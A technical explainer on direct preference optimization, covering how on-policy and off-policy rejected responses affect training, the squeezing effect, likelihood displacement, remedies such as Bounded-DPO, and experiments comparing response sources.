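# On-policy rejected samples in preference optimization: why they help and which failures they miss

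## Preference pairs and what makes them on-policy

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Developers usually apply it near the end of training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, to make the model more helpful or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses to it. The chosen response is the one that a person or an automatic judge preferred, and the rejected response is the other. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

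A rejected response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained. Rejected responses can also come from elsewhere, such as another model, a human writer or a much older version of the same model. On-policy responses are appealing as negative examples because they are mistakes the model really makes. But a model that behaves dangerously once in a million conversations will hardly ever do so in the samples developers use to build the pairs.

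### From a language model to a reward

A prompt $x$ is the text a model receives, and a response $y$ is the text it produces, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

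Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) starts from this product and treats the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is the whole distribution over responses, so two samples for the same prompt will usually differ.

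Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training in most pipelines. It trains the model to imitate good responses by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over a set of demonstrations. This loss has no term for bad responses. Developers then keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure later changes against it.

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

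$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% probability. This preference model cannot represent cyclic preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When it does fit people's preferences, developers can use labelled pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the policy to produce responses that score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's.

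### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to train on the pairs without a separate reward model. The best policy under the KL penalty has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

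The quantity $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. It is the same for both members of a pair, however, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

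Each logarithm is a log-ratio. It is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less probable. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward, $\hat{r}$, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows. Its gradient shows what one training step does:

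$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket acts to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large for pairs the model still ranks wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows.

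Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in both the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the rejected response's to −3, the chosen response becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378.

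So a twentyfold reduction in the rejected response's probability has lowered the weight by only a quarter, and the pair continues to change the model. For the weight to reach 0.05, the two log-ratios would have to be about 29 apart. A log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a response, so a large gap can come from small changes to each token. In a response of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −3 amounts to making each token about 1.5% less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, even though the chosen response has also become less probable.

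### Degrees of on-policy

The DPO formula is the same regardless of who or what wrote the two responses. Whether a response counts as on-policy depends on how it was produced, and authors use different criteria for this.

Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning strictly, as updating the model on responses sampled from its current policy. Anything else is off-policy, including responses replayed from earlier versions of the same model. Taken literally, this means a sample stays on-policy for only one update, because the update changes the policy. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as REINFORCE, work this way. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy, scores them, makes one update and samples again. PPO, a related algorithm, makes several updates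 on each response and filters out responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that produced them.

Preference training more often proceeds in rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm in which the policy at the start of a round generates all the pairs for that round, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The data are therefore slightly stale late in a round. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such methods are only partly online, but still call them on-policy.

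A weaker version samples once, from the reference model, and trains on those pairs throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* outlines its method this way but notes that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. Papers disagree on whether to call such pairs on-policy. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), a guide to training data for robots, calls data on-policy if the initial policy collected it. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also samples its candidates from the initial policy, which is also its reference model, but labels that step "off-policy". Tajwar and colleagues list DPO among the methods without on-policy sampling, even though they note that preference pairs typically come from the reference model. The two usages refer to different points in training. Samples from the reference model are exactly on-policy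 at the first gradient step and become less so as the trained model moves away from it.

The loosest definition ignores who produced the response. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains vision-language models to stop describing things that are not in an image, counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant. A sentence by a human writer would qualify if the model might plausibly have produced it. But a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. A fixed threshold therefore sorts responses by length as much as by how well they fit the model.

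At the start of training, a pair whose chosen response has almost no probability under the reference model gets the same gradient weight as any other pair. The policy and the reference model give the response the same tiny probability, so the log-ratio is 0 and the weight is 0.5. This contradicts another argument by Zhang and colleagues, that such a response has an enormous implicit reward, which drives the weight to zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

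In practice, a model tends to give its own responses a higher probability than responses from other sources. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the two on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and finds this tendency in every starting policy it tests. It is therefore most accurate to call a response more or less on-policy, depending on how close the model that produced it is to the model being trained on it.

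Whether training is online or offline is separate from whether its data is on-policy, as both Zhao and colleagues and *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* point out. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps collecting new data. Pairs that developers sample once from the SFT model and then freeze are offline but start out on-policy. A pipeline that collects new answers from a stronger outside model every day is online but off-policy.

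### One on-policy round

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the procedure that has become conventional:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy. Five is a common number, at a temperature (a setting that controls how varied the samples are) of about 0.8.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drop the rest.
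4. Train the policy with DPO on the resulting pairs, then go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

The procedure is called iterative DPO when it is repeated in this way, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes it as an on-policy method. Self-Rewarding Language Models, one of the systems in that survey, discards pairs whose two scores are equal. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* is stricter. It draws five samples per prompt at temperature 1.0 and pairs the best with the worst only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. Kim and colleagues draw two responses per prompt and let the judge order them. They keep the original model as the reference in every round, although the policy that produces the samples changes.

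With only two samples and no filter, the pair is a plain draw from the policy and the judge merely decides which member is which. With five, the selection itself changes the distribution. *BOND* (2024) derives the distribution of the best of $N$ samples as the policy's own probability for a response times a factor that depends on the response's rank. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives the factor in closed form and proves that it lies between 0 and $N$. Reversing the ranking gives the worst of $N$. If ties are negligible and $G$ is the share of the policy's responses that score higher than $y$, then

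$$\pi_{\text{worst}}(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x) \cdot N\,G^{\,N-1}$$

When the rejected response is the lowest-ranked of five samples, responses at the very bottom of the ranking appear as rejected responses about five times as often as in plain sampling. Responses of median quality appear about 0.31 times as often, and those better than four fifths of the others almost never appear. Bad behaviour is therefore more common among rejected responses than in plain sampling, but at most about five times as common. A failure that the policy produces once in 10,000 responses can make up at most about one in 2,000 rejected responses, and only if the reward model ranks it last. If the reward model scores the failure highly, the same procedure can select it as the chosen response.

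To find lower-scoring rejected responses, Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 on four models from the Llama and Mistral families. Pairing the best and worst responses from the larger pool did not consistently improve results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instruction following, and often made the models worse. The researchers also trained 84 models on pairs from different points of the score distribution. Rejected responses about two standard deviations below the mean score usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing these with chosen responses two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate (the share of comparisons won against a baseline model, corrected for response length) of 48.18%, about 3 points better than the conventional method. Best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds tracked,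 which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign of overfitting.

For practical use, they recommend taking the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of a random five as rejected. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is less extreme than the optimum they found. This method also deliberately discards the extreme tail. That may be sensible for a benchmark of everyday helpfulness, where rare harmful behaviour hardly affects the score, but a safety team would expect to find such behaviour in the tail.

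### Four combinations of sources

The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues describe two common ways to make such a pair: correcting a model's faulty output and inserting errors into a text. The two cases in which both responses share a source bring the total to four combinations.

| Chosen | Rejected | How such a pair can arise |
|---|---|---|
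| On-policy | On-policy | The model answers several times, and a reward model picks out the best and the worst answer |
| Off-policy | On-policy | A person or a stronger model corrects a faulty answer from the model |
| On-policy | Off-policy | Someone inserts errors into a good answer from the model |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | Developers take both answers from a public dataset that other models produced |

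The mixed rows also differ in how on-policy they are. If a correction changes three words, for example, the chosen response is still almost entirely the model's own text.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes two ways of building preference pairs for safety training. The developers first paired a human-written refusal, as the chosen response, with the SFT model's own response, as the rejected one. The SFT model gave the human refusals a low probability, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. The developers then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, to make the SFT model write the refusals itself, and they report that the side effects did not appear. Those refusals are borderline on-policy because the same model wrote them, but under an instruction that changes which responses are likely. They may not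 resemble what the model would say to the bare prompt. Developers can also use a system prompt to elicit bad responses.

Preference data limit what training can correct directly, whatever the source of the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a DPO update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response lies outside the distribution from which the pairs come. This is too strong for a neural network, because all responses share the same parameters and an update on one shifts the probabilities of others. But the gradient contains terms only for responses in the data, whether good or harmful. In an on-policy round, a failure enters the data as a rejected response if the policy produces it within a handful of samples and the reward model scores it below the rest. In pairs from outside sources, it appears if another model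 makes the same mistake or a person thinks to write it down.

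## What training against a rejected response does to the model

DPO lowers the probability of a failure that appears in the data as a rejected response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses must gain whatever the rejected one loses. The DPO loss does not control which ones gain. Training against a bad response can therefore improve the model, narrow its range of answers or make a different bad response more common.

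### Pushing down one response

A language model computes probabilities from logits, which are unbounded scores $z_i$, one for each option. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a real model the options are possible next tokens. It is easier to start with a toy model that has a handful of complete responses, each with its own logit. To push down response $y$, training takes a step of size $\eta$ that reduces $\log p_y$. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit, so the step changes the logits by

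$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

If the rejected response is rare, its logit falls by almost $\eta$. Every other response's logit rises in proportion to that response's own current probability, so the most probable of these responses gets the largest increase.

Suppose the model has four responses and takes a step of $\eta = 1$, which is much larger than a real training step:

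| Response | Before | After pushing down B | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.808 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.110 | 0.252 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

If B is a common failure, pushing it down removes nearly two thirds of its probability and moves 0.19 of the total probability to other responses. Pushing down D, a rare failure, cuts its probability more than fourfold, a larger proportional fall than B's, but D started at only 0.001. The main change is that A gains 0.080, about 99% of it from B and C, even though training pushed down only D. If B and C were good answers, the model has become less varied in exchange for a small absolute drop in failures. That may still be worthwhile if D is dangerous enough.

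For small steps, a simple rule determines which of the other responses gain. Response $i$ becomes more probable only if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 when a single response dominates, and here it is 0.46. With B as the rejected response, C's sum is 0.399, so C loses probability. With D as the rejected response, even B loses probability, because its sum is only 0.301. A rare rejected response adds almost nothing to the left-hand side, so in a concentrated distribution only the most likely response gains probability.

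Unlike in the example, responses in a real model share parameters, so an update against one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses, including responses to other prompts. This can help, because making one wording of a dangerous answer less likely may also make its paraphrases less likely. It can also lower the probability of good responses that resemble the bad one.

### The squeezing effect

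Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the favourite the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier, pushing down one label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other label. They also say that the remaining labels tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated or the rejected label is less probable, and that the favourite tends to gain more when the rejected label is rarer. The four-response example contradicts this last trend, since A gains 0.208 when training pushes down B and only 0.080 when it pushes down D. When the rejected response is rare, a larger share of the favourite's gain comes from the remaining responses, but the gain is smaller.

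In a simulation with 50 labels, Ren and Sutherland started from a distribution concentrated on labels 5 to 11. They first pushed down label 11, the most probable, to imitate an on-policy rejected response. Its probability moved to labels 6, 9 and 10, and the other labels hardly changed. They then started again from the original distribution and pushed down label 42, which had a probability of about $10^{-5}$, to imitate an off-policy rejected response. Label 11 rose sharply and all the others fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

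Ren and Sutherland also trained language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with off-policy DPO on two public preference datasets. The gap between chosen and rejected responses widened, as intended, but nearly every response they tracked became less probable, including paraphrases of the chosen response and eventually the chosen response itself. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). These tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

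However, DPO raises the chosen response at the same time as it pushes down the rejected one. In the four-response model, the chosen logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected logit falls by $\eta$, and the other logits stay the same because the two effects on them cancel. The chosen response therefore cannot lose probability in this model. For example, preferring C to D with a unit step raises the probability of C from 0.099 to 0.230, while A remains twice as probable as B.

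Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), acknowledges the cancellation and explains why squeezing persists in practice. Two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same distribution. The thesis tests this with a simple model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random sequences with upward pushes alone made the distributions flatter. Adding downward pushes of equal strength made them more concentrated.

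This gives one reason to prefer on-policy rejected responses. Their tokens tend to have fairly high probabilities under the model, so pushing them down takes less probability from other tokens. The argument is weaker for rare failures, even if the model produces them itself. A dangerous answer may consist mostly of ordinary tokens, but the few that turn it from a refusal into compliance can be very improbable, and training then acts on them as it does on D.

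### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss falls. The paper calls this displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

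They found both forms in an experiment with one prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

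These responses have only one token, so different contexts cannot be the explanation. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and has a vector $W_i$ for each token. The logit of token $i$ is the inner product of $h$ and $W_i$. Ren and Sutherland's softmax analysis holds $h$ fixed, but in a real model, training also changes $h$. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

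For example, suppose the preferred token "No" has the vector (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (2, 0), and "Yes" has (−1, 1). The update moves $h$ in the direction (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), whose inner product is 2 with "Yes", 0 with "No" and −2 with "Never". If "Yes" starts at a probability of 0.05, "No" at 0.85 and "Never" at 0.10, moving $h$ by half of this vector changes the probabilities to about 0.13, 0.83 and 0.04. "No" therefore loses probability to "Yes", even though it is the preferred token. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises "No" directly, so whether "No" gains or loses overall depends on which effect is stronger.

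For longer responses, the researchers derive a measure of how much displacement a pair is likely to cause, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which compares the wording of two responses, did not predict displacement.

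### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

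The rejected responses were on-policy when training began, but this did not prevent the damage because the paired responses were too similar. Both models already refused most of the requests, and for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never". When the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset.

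Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the result, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. DPO also worked on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models. That set differed from the original pairs in both source and contrast, but the filtered pairs came from the same source as the originals, which suggests that contrast was the cause. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low scores. A model that almost always refuses produces few such pairs, so a developer has to sample many responses or get the compliant ones another way.

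### Why the rejected response comes to dominate

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer another explanation for the decline of chosen responses. Writing $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, they differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each and take the ratio:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

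If the chosen and rejected responses both have probability 0.12, the DPO loss is equally sensitive to each probability. If training raises the chosen response's probability to 0.5 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.01, the loss is 50 times as sensitive to the rejected one's. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks to zero, while the derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ grows without limit if $\beta$ is below 1. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. Because the two responses often share tokens, the chosen response's probability then falls too.

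These derivatives are with respect to probabilities, but training changes parameters. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, and this factor of $p$ cancels the division by a tiny probability, so the training step does not become infinitely large. Yan and colleagues show in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both responses, but they argue that the imbalance still matters over a whole sequence.

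Their toy model, a small neural network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, shows the decline more directly. Four responses are chosen, four are rejected and two never appear in the training pairs. Each chosen or rejected response starts at a probability of 0.12, which leaves a total of 0.04 for the two unseen ones. The probabilities of the chosen responses rise at first while those of the rejected ones fall. Later the chosen responses lose probability too, and the unseen ones gain it.

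To imitate off-policy data, the researchers lowered the starting probability of the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both to 0.02. The decline was mildest when both started at 0.12, and the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6. An on-policy rejected response delays the collapse because its probability starts higher and has further to fall before it is negligible. Reaching 0.001 takes a 120-fold reduction from 0.12, compared with a 20-fold one from 0.02. The delay may be enough in practice, since DPO often makes only one pass through its data while the toy model trained for 500 epochs. Yan and colleagues tested the same four combinations on language models, and on-policy pairs also did best there.

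They describe the lost probability as dispersing at random among unseen responses, which seems to conflict with the squeezing effect. But their toy model has only two unseen responses, so it cannot show whether the probability spreads out or concentrates. In a language model, nearly every possible response is unseen, including those made of the model's most probable tokens.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the DPO loss itself. Training can bring the loss close to zero just by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero, even if the chosen response has become less probable. In their example, the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the chosen response's probability to 0.8 and halving the rejected one's to 0.05 gives a loss of 0.626. Halving the chosen response's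 probability to 0.2 and reducing the rejected one's to 0.001 gives a lower loss, 0.517.

The asymmetry arises partly because such examples have few responses. A chosen response with probability 0.4 can grow at most 2.5-fold, but a response of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability and has plenty of room to rise. The limit matters mainly for individual tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty.

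### Whether off-policy pairs lose their gradient

At the first update, every pair has a weight of one half. The rest of the gradient is, if anything, larger for improbable tokens, because training on a token with probability $p$ changes its own logit in proportion to $1-p$. The gradient therefore does not vanish for very improbable chosen responses at that update, contrary to the claim by Zhang and colleagues. If off-policy pairs had almost no gradient, they could hardly cause squeezing.

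The weight can shrink once the policy has moved away from the reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of an off-policy chosen response from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ while the probability of the rejected response stays the same. The log-ratio is then about 23, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight falls to 0.09. The pair has lost most of its influence, although the model would still almost never produce the chosen response. A weaker version of the claim is therefore true. Because DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, a pair's weight can become small long before its chosen response becomes common.

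For rejected responses, the greater danger is a gradient that stays too large. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such pairs is small, but the weight often does not shrink enough to suppress the push against the rejected response. Training then pushes down an answer the model would not have given, which also takes probability from other answers.

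### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to add an SFT term, which raises the chosen response directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The upward push on the chosen response now has strength $\beta\,\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w) + \alpha$. The first part shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, but $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the first update, and the ratio then grows. Cho and colleagues warn that the model may overfit the chosen responses and drift from the reference model. In their two-response example, $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 were too small to help, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from its starting point. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term prevented the fall in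 refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

Another option is to give the rejected response a smaller coefficient than the chosen one. Yan and colleagues call this Flex-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta_l \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

One experiment on a poetry-writing task fixed $\beta_w$ at 0.1 and lowered $\beta_l$. Below about 0.08, further reductions did not consistently improve the results. As $\beta_l$ approaches zero, the rejected response stops contributing to training and the method becomes similar to SFT. This is a disadvantage for safety training, because the rejected response may be the only part of the data that contains the dangerous behaviour.

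DPO-Positive leaves the two coefficients equal but subtracts a penalty, $\lambda \max(0, -\hat{r}_w)$, from the margin when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO gives the same margin of 0.5 whether the chosen and rejected log-ratios are −1 and −6 or +2 and −3. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty reduces the first margin to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Cho and colleagues object that once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, the model can still lower its loss just by suppressing the rejected one. In their toy experiments, DPO-Positive still allowed responses from outside the training pairs to gain probability.

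Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the model can reduce the loss by lowering the rejected response's probability. It replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ is now a number between 0 and 1. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even if the policy's probability reaches zero. They prove that, for a single pair and as long as the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its original probability.

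The same limit weakens the push against rare failures. With $\lambda = 0.5$, once the rejected response is a hundred times less probable than it was under the reference model, the mixture reduces the push on its log-probability to about 1% of what the DPO weight alone would give. That is sensible when the failure is an awkward phrase, but the training signal fades too early when a developer needs a dangerous behaviour to become a million times rarer.

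Ren and Sutherland instead change the model before DPO starts. They first train it to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are not improbable when DPO pushes them down. The model was slightly worse at first, and won 47% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model when ChatGPT was the judge. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. In a thesis, Ren considers the method generally safe if the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one, but warns that DPO may not fully undo the effect of imitating harmful text. Ren suggests removing sensitive content from the rejected responses first, or training on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

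## Choosing the source of each response

Researchers have compared sources for the chosen and rejected responses by training copies of the same model on different kinds of pairs and measuring the results. On-policy pairs usually give better results. But changing the source nearly always changes something else, such as the quality of the responses or the person or model that labels them, and these differences account for part of the advantage.

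### Changing one source at a time

Yan and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024, on two bilingual Chinese-English models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. They sampled eight answers to each training problem in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst by referring to the standard solution. After they dropped problems whose answers were all good or all bad, 5,826 on-policy pairs remained. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's worked solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, an earlier and weaker model. They trained each model with DPO for one epoch on each of the four combinations of on-policy or off-policy chosen and rejected answers.

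The test consisted of 2,000 other MATH problems and 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not used in training. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that earned a 5, which required both a correct result and correct reasoning.

| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
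| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Comparing rows with the same chosen source isolates the effect of the rejected source. For the 13B model, switching to on-policy rejected answers adds 8.8 points if the chosen answers are on-policy and 6.0 if they are off-policy. For the 33B model, the same switch adds 3.0 points with on-policy chosen answers but subtracts 2.4 points with off-policy ones.

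The smaller model's averages weight the two tests the wrong way round, as if SuperCLUE-Math had 2,000 problems and MATH 1,072. With the right weights, the model scores 20.1% before training and 23.6%, 19.8%, 17.2% and 15.9% in the four conditions, in the order of the table. The ranking stays the same, but on-policy rejected answers now add 6.4 or 4.0 points.

The "on-policy" answers for the 13B model also came from the 33B model, because the smaller one could not produce enough good answers. Yan and colleagues measured an average log-probability per token for these answers of −0.36 under the 33B model and −0.92 under the 13B model, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.40. They consider the two models' outputs close to identically distributed, but this gap suggests a looser match. Qwen's answers averaged −1.71 under the 13B model, or about 0.18. The 13B model,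 which gained most from "on-policy" pairs, therefore learned from answers that were closer to its own than Qwen's were, but not from its own mistakes.

A second problem affects both models. The off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, and Yan and colleagues do not describe selecting among them, whereas GPT-4 chose each on-policy rejected answer as the worst of eight. The weaker model may make errors that the stronger model would never make, and training against those errors would teach the stronger model little. The experiment cannot show whether rejected answers from another model of equal ability would have done as badly.

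Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy pairs to a smaller drop in the probability of the rejected answers. When both answers were on-policy, the 33B model's log-probability for rejected answers fell by 0.004 per token, compared with 0.313 when the chosen answers were its own and the rejected ones were Qwen's. The larger drop did not improve the score. Over a 200-token answer, the smaller drop roughly halves the total probability, while the larger one divides it by about $10^{27}$.

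In both models, the chosen responses also became slightly less probable when the chosen and rejected responses were both on-policy, and more probable in the other three conditions. The best results came from the only condition with this fall, known as likelihood displacement, so a small drop in the probability of chosen responses does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

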